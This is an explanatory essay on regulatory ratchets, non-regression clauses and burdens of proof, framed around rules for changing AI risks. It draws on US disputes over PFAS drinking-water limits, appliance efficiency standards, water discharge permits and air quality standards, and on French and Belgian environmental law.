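# Ratchets and Burdens of Proof in Rules for Changing AI Risks

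## What a regulatory ratchet is and who bears the burden of proof

In April 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a limit of 4 parts per trillion in public drinking water for PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals. The agency must review the limit at least every six years, and under the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations* each revision "shall maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". So the EPA may tighten the limit but not weaken it.

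A ratchet is a legal device that makes a rule easier to tighten than to loosen, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The best-known legal examples are in environmental law, but rules for artificial intelligence raise the same design question, since regulators write them while knowing little about the hazards and expect to revise them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares four prominent AI frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four provided for change, but none specified what kind of information should prompt it. The paper does not treat this as necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. But the omission leaves open whether the evidence that would justify adding a duty would also be enough to remove one.

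### Baselines

A non-regression clause, known in US environmental law as an anti-backsliding clause, forbids any reduction in the level of protection. To apply one, officials and judges need a baseline level of protection against which to judge whether a change is a weakening.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a change counts as a weakening. The 2024 rule also covered several related chemicals, and in May 2026 the EPA proposed to remove those limits, arguing mainly that it had adopted them by an unlawful procedure. The agency adds in *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) that the compliance deadlines have not yet passed, so "the baseline for comparison is no regulation" and removal takes no protection away. The environmental advocacy group EWG disagrees, and its *Trump EPA guts landmark PFAS tap water protections* (2026)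 says the plan almost certainly breaches the anti-backsliding clause. Removal is plainly a weakening if the baseline is the text of the 2024 rule, but not if it is the water now coming out of the tap.

A baseline also needs a unit, such as the numerical limit or the protection it provides. If new toxicology showed that 5 parts per trillion harmed nobody, raising the limit to 5 would relax the number but arguably keep the same protection. In *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections*, Mitchell and Munro examine non-regression clauses in trade, investment and environmental treaties. They write that these clauses may leave problems unaddressed, including how to identify and measure a regression.

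### Defaults and burdens

The default is the rule that applies while nobody has proved anything either way. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and persuade the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how strong the evidence must be. American courts use these standards, in increasing order of strictness: "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) in most civil suits, "clear and convincing evidence" in some weightier ones, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction.

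Lawyers further divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker unsure. A law can place the two on different parties. For instance, it might require a manufacturer to test a solvent and hand over the results, while the regulator still has to persuade a court that the solvent is dangerous. This matters most where one side controls the evidence, because under a permissive default a company with no duty to produce evidence can benefit from not looking for it.

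Suppose a study follows 10,000 people whose water contains the solvent and 10,000 whose water does not. Sixty people in the exposed group develop a kidney disease, compared with 50 in the other. That is a 20 percent higher risk, but with so few cases, chance could easily account for it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a risk 17 percent lower to one 74 percent higher.

Two countries could use this study and reach opposite decisions. One permits the solvent unless the regulator shows that it raises the risk of disease. The interval includes zero effect, so the regulator can't show this and the solvent stays in use. The other prohibits the solvent unless the maker shows that it raises the risk by no more than, say, 10 percent. The interval extends well past 10 percent, so the maker can't show this and the solvent stays off the market. Both countries interpret the study the same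 way, and they differ only in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

Under a ratchet, the default depends on what the regulator has already done. A country might start out permissive, then restrict the solvent after one alarming study. If the 60-to-50 study arrives a year later and leaves the evidence as a whole inconclusive, that is not enough to lift the restriction. Had the two studies come in the opposite order, the country might never have restricted the solvent, even though it would have the same evidence.

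US drinking-water law partly follows this structure. Before the EPA regulates a new contaminant, it must find that the substance may harm health, that it occurs or probably will occur in public supplies often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and that regulation offers a meaningful chance to reduce the risk. The agency bears this burden, though the word "may" keeps it fairly light. Once a limit exists, anyone who wants a weaker one faces the ban on weakening.

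### Three forms of asymmetry

A full ratchet forbids loosening a rule, whatever the evidence shows. InforMEA's *Non-Regression and Progression*, a glossary entry on a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, for example, defines non-regression as a principle that "prohibits any recession of environmental law" or of existing protection, and that places protective norms among the rules that no one may revoke.

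A legislature or court can instead adopt a conditional ratchet, which allows loosening but sets a higher standard of proof for it than for tightening. Bryner (2022), in *Never Look Back*, also uses the term non-regression but would let governments relax environmental rules where they have a clear justification, so the term can refer to either kind of ratchet. Sulyok (2023) describes a more exact test used by Hungary's Constitutional Court. The judges first ask whether the new law weakens protection compared with the old one. If it does, they ask whether the amendment serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. Only competing human rights and constitutional goals count as legitimate aims, so a wish to simplify bureaucratic procedures cannot justify weaker protection, however strong the evidence behind it.

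A law can also add procedure without changing the standard of proof. It might let an agency tighten a rule in the usual way but require an independent scientific review, a second agency's consent or a vote in the legislature before the agency loosens it. Loosening then takes longer and costs more, and the existing rule stays in force in the meantime. Added procedure can also make tightening slower. *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS* (Vargas, 2026) explains that, under the EPA's new reading of the drinking-water law, the agency would have to hold two successive rounds of public comment before it set a limit for a new contaminant, rather than the one round it held in 2024.

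### False alarms and missed hazards

Regulators can raise a false alarm by restricting something harmless, or miss a hazard by leaving something harmful unrestricted. The country that prohibits the solvent has raised a false alarm if it is harmless, and the permissive country has missed a hazard if the solvent causes kidney disease. With a given body of evidence, a regulator can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Requiring stronger proof before any restriction reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards. Only better evidence can reduce both.

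A ratchet mainly changes how long errors last. A regulator who discovers a missed hazard can tighten the rule in the ordinary way, but a restriction based on a false alarm stays until someone meets the harder test for loosening it or, under a full ratchet, until the legislature changes the law. In return, officials loosen fewer sound restrictions by mistake or under pressure. Bryner worries that in an economic crisis, including the long aftermath of the covid-19 pandemic, governments may roll back environmental rules to speed up recovery, and vulnerable people will bear the harm. Whether a ratchet is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful each kind of error is.

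### The ordinary rule in US administrative law

Ordinarily, an American agency that changes a rule must give reasons, and courts apply the same test whether the change tightens or loosens the rule. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983).

The case concerned "passive restraints" in cars, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves. Over some 60 rulemaking notices, the government had imposed, amended, rescinded and reimposed a requirement to fit them. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, assuming that manufacturers would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency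 concluded that it could no longer reliably predict a significant rise in belt use, so it considered the cost of about $1 billion unreasonable. It rescinded the requirement, and insurers sued.

The car manufacturers wanted judges to review the rescission of a rule as leniently as they review an agency's refusal to make one. The court of appeals instead held that, because of how Congress had reacted to earlier versions of the requirement, the agency owed "increasingly clear and convincing reasons" for dropping it. That standard amounts to a conditional ratchet created by judges. The Supreme Court rejected both positions and held that an agency rescinding a rule must meet the same test as when it makes one. It must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts to its choice. It fails if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem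 or its explanation contradicts the evidence. If there is any presumption, the Court wrote, it is "against changes in current policy" that the record does not justify, not against safety regulation. The Court allowed that deregulation may be easier to justify, since removing a rule may cost less than imposing one.

The agency still lost because, according to Pierce's (2026) summary of the decision, it had failed to consider an alternative to rescission and had relied on a factual finding that conflicted with the record. Justice Rehnquist, joined by three colleagues, dissented in part. He thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules.

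Unlike *State Farm*, which was about loosening a rule, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) dealt with a tightening. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission, which polices indecency on American radio and television, decided for the first time that a single expletive, used without its literal meaning, could break the rules. A court of appeals asked for a fuller explanation because the Commission was changing its policy, but the Supreme Court reversed. An agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, have good reasons for the new policy, and believe the new policy is better. It does not have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. The Commission also did not need empirical proof that isolated swearing harms children. The Court added that an agency may have to explain more if it had earlier made factual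 findings or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

Those qualifications make existing rules, strict or lax, a little harder to change. A company that has paid for equipment to meet a strict standard can plead reliance on it, and a broadcaster can plead reliance on a lax one. An agency that rescinds a policy because it believes the policy unlawful must also consider narrower remedies, as the Supreme Court held in 2020 in an immigration policy case that Vargas discusses. An agency that meets these requirements can still make the change. Under these rules alone, the EPA could weaken a drinking-water limit if it explained itself well enough, but the statute's revision clause prevents it from doing so.

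### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle also concerns acting under uncertainty, but it applies mainly to whether to restrict something in the first place. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states the weak version of the principle, which is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction but lowers the standard of proof. A regulator could cite the 60-to-50 study as a ground for concern, but would still have to argue that the threat is serious and the measure cost-effective.

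The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity that may cause serious harm, who must show that it is acceptably safe before it can go ahead. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, explicitly puts the burden on the proponent.

Some uses of the precautionary principle don't fit neatly into one version. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) defines the principle much as the Rio Declaration does and acknowledges that lawyers still dispute its exact contours. But it argues that the principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. On this view, governments are required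 to take precautions, not just permitted to. Requiring AI developers to prove their systems safe would be a further step.

Neither version is a ratchet. Under the strong version, a maker who proves that a product is safe may sell it, whereas a full ratchet would keep the restriction even after that proof. The drinking-water statute combines a ratchet with something closer to weak precaution, since the EPA can act on a contaminant that only "may" be harmful and cannot later lower the level of protection.

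## US laws that forbid weakening an environmental standard

Besides the ban on weakening drinking-water limits, Congress has written similar clauses for appliance energy efficiency, permits to discharge waste into rivers and lakes, and air pollution controls. These clauses bind the agencies that write the rules, but Congress can still repeal a standard, or the clause protecting it, by passing an ordinary law. The four clauses have different baselines and exceptions, and judges in the leading cases spent far more time on those than on whether a weaker standard would cause harm.

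### Appliance efficiency

Section 325 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act has the Department of Energy set minimum efficiency standards for products such as refrigerators, air conditioners and lamps. Within six years of each new standard, the department must either propose an amended one or publish a finding that the existing one needs no amendment. Section 325(o) bars the Secretary of Energy from prescribing "any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a product, or one that lowers its minimum required efficiency. It also bars increases in maximum water use, but only for showerheads, faucets, toilets and urinals. The clause is a full ratchet because it has no exception for cost or new evidence.

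An early dispute was over which standard counted as the baseline. In January 2001, at the end of the Clinton administration, the department published a rule requiring new central air conditioners to be about 30 percent more efficient than the existing minimum. Manufacturers had until 2006 to comply. The incoming Bush administration postponed the rule's effective date, then replaced it with a standard about 20 percent above the existing minimum. The replacement was still stricter than the minimum in force, so it was a weakening only if the 2001 rule was already the baseline.

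The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) that the clause protected a standard once it was published, even though manufacturers still had years to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) quotes the central passage, in which the court reasoned that a standard becomes the required minimum on publication and that the clause then restricts the department's ability "to weaken that standard at any point thereafter".

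In May 2025 the department announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, most of them appliance standards. *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, counts 16 categories of appliances and equipment whose standards the department would weaken or rescind. For some products, the department proposed returning to the level Congress originally wrote into the statute. It argued that section 325(o) protects only those levels and that it may therefore undo any tightening of its own.

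Suppose Congress had set a limit of 100 kilowatt-hours a year for some product, and the department had later lowered it to 80 and then to 60. On the usual reading of the clause, the department could never again raise the limit above 60, but on its own reading it could raise it back up to 100 at any time.

The department argues that because the standards Congress wrote often use the words "maximum" and "minimum", the same words in section 325(o) must refer to those standards. It also cites legislative history and argues that a standard that once made economic sense can stop making sense. *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, finds this reading strained. The clause applies to every "covered product", including products the department itself added to the program. Congress never wrote standards for those products, so under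 the department's reading the clause would have no effect on them. The department seems willing to accept that result, since it also argues that the clause applies only to products the statute names.

Legal Planet has other objections. The next subsection uses "maximum" for the department's own standards, so the word isn't reserved for standards set by Congress. Anyone who petitions for an amended standard must show that it would save significant energy, which would be an odd requirement if amendments could also weaken a standard. And Congress could easily have said so if it had wanted to protect only its own standards.

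*Abraham* is a further obstacle because the department had set the air-conditioner standard in that case by rule. The Second Circuit's decisions do not bind other appeals courts, but the department can't count on those courts to defer to it either. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency, as they had before. On the economic argument, Legal Planet replies that a ban on weakening gives manufacturers a reason to look for cheaper ways to comply, because they cannot lobby the department for a lower standard instead.

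The department has a better case on water. In *Louisiana v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2024), the Fifth Circuit found no sign that Congress had given the department power to regulate how much water dishwashers and washing machines use. Section 325(o) mentions water use only for the four kinds of plumbing fixture, so it may not prevent the department from dropping the other water limits.

The department could also delist a product. In May 2025, it proposed withdrawing its decision that air cleaners are a covered product, which would end every requirement for air cleaners. Beveridge & Diamond expects the department to argue that it need not justify such a withdrawal and that section 325(o) does not apply.

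As of late September 2025, most of these plans were still proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service, the comment period had closed in most cases, the department had published nothing further, and nobody appeared to have sued yet. The department was finalizing one delisting. A coalition of states had filed objections in July, and some associations of appliance manufacturers had warned that states would set differing standards of their own and that cheaper, less efficient imports would enter the market. Companies that have already paid to meet a strict standard can have good reasons to want it kept.

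### Drinking water

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears all challenges to national drinking-water limits, reads the revision clause of the Safe Drinking Water Act as a full ratchet. As Earthjustice, NRDC and Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) point out in comments to the EPA, an individual water system can seek a variance or exemption if it shows unusual or compelling technical or economic obstacles, but this does not change the national limit.

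The Act contains another ratchet, which applies before a limit exists. In 2011 the EPA formally determined that it should regulate perchlorate, a rocket-fuel ingredient that can harm infants' brain development. That determination required the agency to propose a limit within 24 months and issue it within another 18 (*NRDC v. Regan*, D.C. Circuit 2023). The EPA never issued one, and in 2020 it withdrew the determination, relying on scientific information that had become available since 2011.

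Two of the three judges held that the EPA had no power to withdraw its determination to regulate perchlorate. The Act provides that the agency "shall" regulate once it has made a determination, and has no provision for reversing one. Under the majority's rule, better evidence would not have helped the agency. The third judge, Florence Pan, agreed with the outcome but also examined the evidence. She called the withdrawal "arbitrary" and "capricious" and rejected the agency's claim that perchlorate was occurring at lower levels (Glass 2023, *Court*, Associated Press).

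That decision shaped the dispute over PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA and PFOS. Besides limiting those two, the 2024 rule set limits of 10 parts per trillion for three related chemicals, PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA (GenX). It also used a "hazard index" to limit mixtures of these three and a fourth, PFBS. To calculate the index, a water system divides each chemical's concentration by its health-based level and adds up the results. The total may not exceed 1. Water with 8 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and PFNA would meet both individual limits but fail the hazard index, with a total of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

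Water utilities and chemical manufacturers sued in June 2024. The *Final Opening Brief* (2026) of the American Water Works Association and the Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies argues, among other things, that the EPA had to make a final determination to regulate the related chemicals and their mixtures before proposing limits on them. The EPA had proposed the determination and the limits together in 2023 and finalized them together in 2024. It defended this procedure in court in December 2024. After the change of administration it adopted the challengers' position, and in September 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit to vacate (annul) that part of the rule.

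The court refused in January 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026). The law firm Liskow's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid to Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule* suggests the judges may have been wary of letting the agency do through litigation what the statute may not let it do by rule. In February the EPA asked the court to split off the disputed limits and put that part of the case on hold, and the court refused in March. In May the agency proposed to rescind the limits itself. The court heard oral argument on September 18, 2026, according to the timeline in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. No ruling had appeared by late November.

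The May proposal relies entirely on the alleged procedural error. The EPA writes that it has not reassessed its findings on health, cost or how often the chemicals occur, and it does not invite comments on them. It had little choice, given the two ratchets. Proof that the chemicals were harmless might satisfy the revision clause, since removing a useless limit would not reduce protection, but after *Regan* such proof could not reverse the determinations to regulate.

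Cost savings don't help the agency justify repeal either. The EPA estimates that dropping the PFHxS limits would save about $11.6 million a year and forgo about $6.7 million in quantified benefits. The savings are small because only three water systems would have needed treatment for PFHxS alone, while another 212 would have treated for it along with PFOA or PFOS. In an ordinary rulemaking, this comparison could be the main argument for repeal, though it would be incomplete because the agency lacked the data to make the same estimate for the other chemicals. Earthjustice and other commenters calculate that systems serving at least 15 million people have found levels above the 2024 limits in at least one sample.

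The EPA distinguishes *Regan* because the perchlorate case was about new science, while this one is about an agency exceeding its powers. The environmental groups answer that the supposed error affects only the limits. The EPA gave notice of its determinations to regulate, took comments on them and then made them final, as the Act requires. If those determinations stand and the EPA is right about the proper sequence, it had to propose new limits by April 26, 2026, two years after making the determinations. On that view, the EPA should fix its procedural mistake by repeating the procedure. Vargas likewise expects challengers to argue that the agency should have considered keeping the determinations while correcting the limits.

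The EPA also argues that the revision clause covers only lawfully issued limits. It reasons that a court can vacate an unlawful limit without this counting as forbidden backsliding, so the agency should be able to correct one too. The environmental groups reply that the clause applies to "any revision" and doesn't mention lawfulness, and that revising a text includes correcting its faults.

The comparison with courts is a weak point in the EPA's case. A court that annuls a rule has heard both sides and has no policy of its own to advance. The agency would be judging its predecessor's work and would gain a power that the clause denies it. Long technical rules usually contain something that a later administration could call a legal error. It would be strange to make an agency keep enforcing a rule it sincerely believes is unlawful, but here the question was already before a court.

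### Discharge permits

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge waste into a river or lake, and must renew it every five years. Section 402(o), which Congress added in 1987, generally forbids weakening the limits when a permit is renewed, so the baseline for each plant is its own previous permit.

Some permit limits reflect what treatment technology can achieve. Where the EPA has not yet issued national guidelines for an industry, the official writing the permit sets these limits using professional judgment. If the EPA later issues laxer guidelines, the plant cannot use them to weaken its permit. Legal Planet's *Legal Safeguards Against Deregulation* describes this as the opposite of a grandfather clause, which usually protects existing businesses from new requirements.

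Section 402(o) is a conditional ratchet. It allows a weaker limit in these situations:

- The plant has changed materially and substantially since it got the permit, in a way that justifies a weaker limit.
- New information has emerged that would have justified a weaker limit at the time.
- The official made a technical mistake or misinterpreted the law when setting a limit by professional judgment.
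- Events outside the plant's control make a weaker limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists.
- The plant has obtained one of several modifications that the Act provides for elsewhere.
- The plant installed the required treatment equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit.

Even when an exception applies, the new limit must comply with the national guidelines in force at renewal and must not cause a breach of water quality standards.

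The exception for new information excludes "revised regulations, guidance, or test methods". Suppose an official sets a plant's zinc limit believing that a certain filter removes 95 percent of the zinc. Trials later show that the filter never removes more than 80 percent from the plant's kind of waste. The official would have set a weaker limit if the trial results had been available, so the plant can ask for one. But if the EPA only issues new guidance recommending weaker zinc limits, the plant can't rely on it, because nothing new has been learned about the filter.

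The exclusion of test methods is harder on the plant. A more sensitive laboratory method might detect zinc that the old method missed, so that a plant that had always met its limit now appears to exceed it. The plant can't cite the new method as a reason to relax the limit, even though its discharge hasn't changed. Congress presumably worried that plants would look for favorable methods, but the exclusion also applies to genuine improvements in measurement.

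Other permit limits depend on how much of a pollutant a particular river can absorb. Regulators calculate a total load that is compatible with the river's quality standard, then divide it among the dischargers. A new division can count as new information only if the combined discharge goes down and the reduction does not come merely from one discharger cutting its pollution to comply with the Act. Otherwise, one plant's cleanup could allow another plant to pollute more.

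A plant can also get a weaker limit without presenting new findings, depending on the condition of the river. If the river already meets its quality standard, the weaker limit must be consistent with the state's policy against degrading clean water. If the river fails the standard, the revised limits taken together must still ensure that the river will eventually meet it.

The exception for legal mistakes is relevant to the PFAS dispute because Congress wrote it into the Clean Water Act in 1987 but did not include one in the drinking-water clause in 1996. An opponent of the EPA could argue that Congress would have included one if it had wanted officials to be able to correct an unlawful drinking-water standard. The EPA could reply that a permit is different from a national rule, and that an unlawful rule was never a valid baseline.

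### Air quality

The EPA sets national air quality standards, which limit the concentrations of pollutants such as ozone in outdoor air. It designates areas that exceed a standard as "nonattainment" areas, and their states must impose extra controls on polluters. Under section 172(e) of the Clean Air Act, if the EPA relaxes a standard that protects public health, it must issue requirements within 12 months for every area that had not met the old standard. Those requirements must provide for controls "not less stringent than the controls applicable to areas designated nonattainment" before the change.

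If the standard is 70 units, a city whose air measures 80 violates it. If the EPA then relaxes the standard to 85, the city complies, but its factories must keep running their pollution controls. A cleaner city at 60 units never had the extra controls, and section 172(e) does not impose them. The EPA can therefore revise its view of what concentration is safe, while the places that had the most pollution keep their protections. Legal Planet notes that this makes a relaxation worth much less to industry.

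The main cases arose from changes that the EPA regarded as making standards stricter. In 1997 it adopted an ozone standard of 0.08 parts per million averaged over eight hours, replacing one of 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. When it set out the transition in 2004, it accepted that Congress would not have wanted controls to lapse merely because a standard had become stricter, so it applied the principle of section 172(e) anyway. But it left out some measures, including the stricter permit requirements for large new or expanded plants in polluted areas, and the fees that major polluters in the worst areas must pay if those areas miss their deadline.

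In *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the principle applied and held that the omitted measures were also "controls". A fee or a permit requirement can restrain pollution, just as an emissions limit on a factory can. If the EPA could choose which measures counted as controls, it could remove much of what the ratchet protected without formally abandoning it.

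The issue returned after the EPA tightened the ozone standard again in 2008, to 0.075 parts per million, and later revoked the 1997 standard. Some areas were still officially classed as failing the 1997 standard, although their air had since improved enough to meet the 2008 one. The EPA released these areas from the old controls, but in 2018 the D.C. Circuit held, in a second *South Coast* decision, that it could not do so. To be released, an area had to go through the Act's procedure for changing its status, which requires it to show, among other things, that the improvement is permanent.

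These cases raise the problem of units again. An eight-hour average and a one-hour average measure different things, so a new standard can be stricter in general and still remove an obligation in a particular place.

### Ways round a clause

Agencies that want to weaken a protected standard have often started by disputing the baseline from which weakening is measured. The Energy Department would measure from the levels Congress set decades ago. The EPA would measure the disputed PFAS limits from no regulation at all, because the compliance deadlines have not passed. The court in *Abraham* rejected much the same reasoning for appliance standards, although under a differently worded statute.

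The EPA supports its baseline by citing *City of Waukesha v. EPA* (2003), in which the D.C. Circuit accepted that the clause preserves the protection a current limit "actually provides". But that case concerned limits on radioactive substances, and the ones the EPA had decided to keep dated from the 1970s, so the judges did not have to consider a limit that nobody yet had to meet. If the EPA's reading prevails, the ratchet will not protect a new drinking-water limit until its compliance deadline. For the PFAS limits, that is five years, which is longer than a presidential term.

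An agency can also keep a limit unchanged but postpone the deadline for meeting it. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water* describes a companion proposal under which water systems could apply for up to two more years, until 2031, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. The EPA presents this as upholding the limits, which would stay at 4 parts per trillion, but people served by those systems would drink more of the chemicals in the meantime. Under the EPA's argument about baselines, each extension would also lengthen the period in which the agency could repeal a limit and claim to have taken nothing away.

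Conceding error in court is more complicated, because the judges have to cooperate. In 2023 the Energy Department set standards for gas furnaces and commercial water heaters that only "condensing" models can meet. These models recover extra heat from the exhaust but often need new venting. Gas associations argued that the rules violated a separate provision of the Act, which forbids standards that would take products with distinct "performance characteristics" off the market. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standards two to one in November 2025.

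The gas associations asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in April 2026 the government switched sides and told the Court it agreed with them. *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (Neustater, Welling and Mann, 2026) reports that on June 8 the Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's decision and told that court to reconsider in light of the government's new position, without ruling on who was right. The standards remain in effect in the meantime, and the D.C. Circuit could uphold them again. If it strikes them down, the Act's ban on weakening will not have applied, because the Secretary will not have prescribed an "amended standard".

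Courts do not always accept such a concession. The D.C. Circuit twice refused to let the EPA avoid defending the PFAS limits. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court also upheld the EPA's 2024 soot standard, although the government had asked it to revoke the standard. The judges rejected the argument by industry groups and Republican-led states that the EPA lacked the power to issue it. A concession removes a rule's main defender, but environmental groups or states can often defend the rule instead, and the judges still have to decide what the law means.

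An agency can also leave a standard in place and not enforce it. Section 325(o) restricts the standards the Secretary may prescribe, but it does not govern how many manufacturers the department pursues. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. When the Energy Department does enforce a standard, it has wide discretion over the penalty. The maximum is $575 per violation, so a manufacturer that sold 100,000 substandard units could owe up to $57.5 million. Neustater and colleagues, who practice in this field, write that settlements are sometimes well under 10 percent of the maximum. The department offers these discounts to get products into compliance quickly, so they are not evidence that it has given up on its standards. But a less committed department could use the same discretion to set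 penalties so low that manufacturers could ignore a standard at almost no cost.

The two water laws offer some protection against this, because they let private citizens sue violators. A plant that exceeds its discharge permit may face a lawsuit from an environmental group even if the regulator does nothing.

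## Non-regression in constitutions, treaties and trade agreements

A judge can apply the US ban on weaker appliance standards by comparing the old limit on a refrigerator's energy use with the new one. Many constitutions, statutes and treaties instead forbid regression in general terms, without numerical limits. A court or panel must then decide what counts as protection, how large a reduction matters and which reasons can excuse it. It may also have to decide whether the principle binds the legislature or only the officials below it.

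### France

France put non-regression into its environmental code in 2016, in a biodiversity law. Under the code, environmental protection can only improve, in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. Senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution. The Conseil held that the principle binds the government when it issues regulations, within the limits that each statute sets. Because Parliament created the principle by ordinary law, it can depart from it by passing another.

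The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, enforced the principle against the government in *Fédération Allier Nature* (2017). A decree had changed the list of projects that need an environmental assessment. For some types of project, it replaced compulsory assessment with case-by-case screening. The court did not consider this a regression, because officials would still have to order an assessment for any project likely to do significant harm. For other types, the decree replaced screening with an exemption. The court held that such an exemption is lawful only if, given their nature, size and location and the state of scientific knowledge, projects of that type are unlikely to have significant effects. It annulled the exemption for small motor-sports grounds because someone might build one in or beside a sensitive habitat. Non-regression therefore works as a conditional ratchet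 on the French executive, which can weaken a protection if evidence shows that significant harm is unlikely.

Parliament is subject only to the constitution, which since 2005 has included a Charter for the Environment. Article 1 gives everyone the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health. The Conseil d'État, which also advises on bills, explains how this right limits legislators in *Proposition de loi visant à atténuer une surtransposition* (2026). They may amend or repeal earlier laws, but may not strip the right of its legal guarantees. Any restriction on the right must rest on a constitutional requirement or a reason of general interest, and must be proportionate to its aim.

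Three laws on neonicotinoids have tested this rule. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through the whole plant and can harm bees and birds. The 2016 biodiversity law banned them from September 2018. In 2020, after aphids had spread a virus through the sugar beet crop, Parliament allowed exemptions for sugar beet. The government's bill, as published by the Assemblée nationale, limited the exemptions to treated seeds and ended them on 1 July 2023. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the whole 2020 law. According to *Loi réintroduisant les néonicotinoïdes* (Grimonprez and Bouchema, 2020), it accepted that a reason of general interest justified restricting the Charter right.

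The second law, in 2025, began as a bill to repeal the ban outright. A later Assemblée nationale report recounts that the two chambers softened it into an exemption modeled on the one from 2020. The exemption mainly concerned acetamiprid, the only neonicotinoid that the EU still approves. On 7 August 2025, the Conseil constitutionnel struck it down because Parliament had not limited it to crops facing an identified and serious threat, required it to be temporary, or regulated how farmers could use the products.

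The two laws had similar justifications, and in 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel accepted that protecting farm production and sparing French growers unfair competition within Europe were aims of general interest. The outcomes differed because the 2020 exemption matched its justification more closely. In 2020, Parliament cited an emergency in one crop and loosened the ban for that crop, for less than three years. In 2025, it cited threats to some crops but opened the exemption to all crops, with no end date. The Conseil d'État notes that the 2025 decision did not address proportionality, so the judges never weighed the harm from acetamiprid against the benefit to farmers. WWF France (2026) cites another decision, from March 2025, against a similarly broad measure, which would have exempted fish farms from all legislation protecting water resources and aquatic ecosystems.

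Parliament tried again in 2026 with a narrower text. It covers acetamiprid and a related insecticide, flupyradifurone, and only for sugar beet, cherries, apples and hazelnuts. According to the Ministère de l'Agriculture's *La loi d'urgence pour la protection et la souveraineté agricoles* (2026), the ban stays unless Anses, France's food and environmental safety agency, finds that the conditions for an exemption are met. An exemption lasts one year, and the government can renew it at most twice. According to LCP's *Acétamipride*, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld this law on 14 August 2026 with two reservations, one about the area an exemption covers and one about the time Anses has to decide.

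None of this required anyone to show that the insecticides were safer than Parliament had thought in 2016. A Senate bill from earlier in 2026, covering the same crops and substances, allowed an exemption where alternatives were missing or plainly inadequate. An alternative counted as adequate if it protected the crop about as well and did not cost substantially more. Meeting that test takes evidence about farmers' needs, not about the hazard. If anything, the evidence of a hazard had grown stronger, since the European Commission had sharply lowered its safety reference values for acetamiprid and started an early review.

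The government found a more specific rule harder to get around than the Charter. It had used the 2020 law to allow beet seeds treated with two other neonicotinoids, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, in 2021 and 2022. But the European Commission had expressly banned outdoor use of both substances. Conseil d'État's *Néonicotinoïdes : pas de dérogation possible à l'interdiction européenne* (2023), published after the seeds had been planted, announced that the exemptions had therefore been illegal.

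### Belgium

Article 23 of the Belgian constitution guarantees social rights, including the rights to health and to a healthy environment. Belgian courts infer from it a "standstill" obligation, under which a legislature may significantly reduce protection only for reasons of general interest. Unlike the French statutory principle, this obligation binds parliaments as well as governments.

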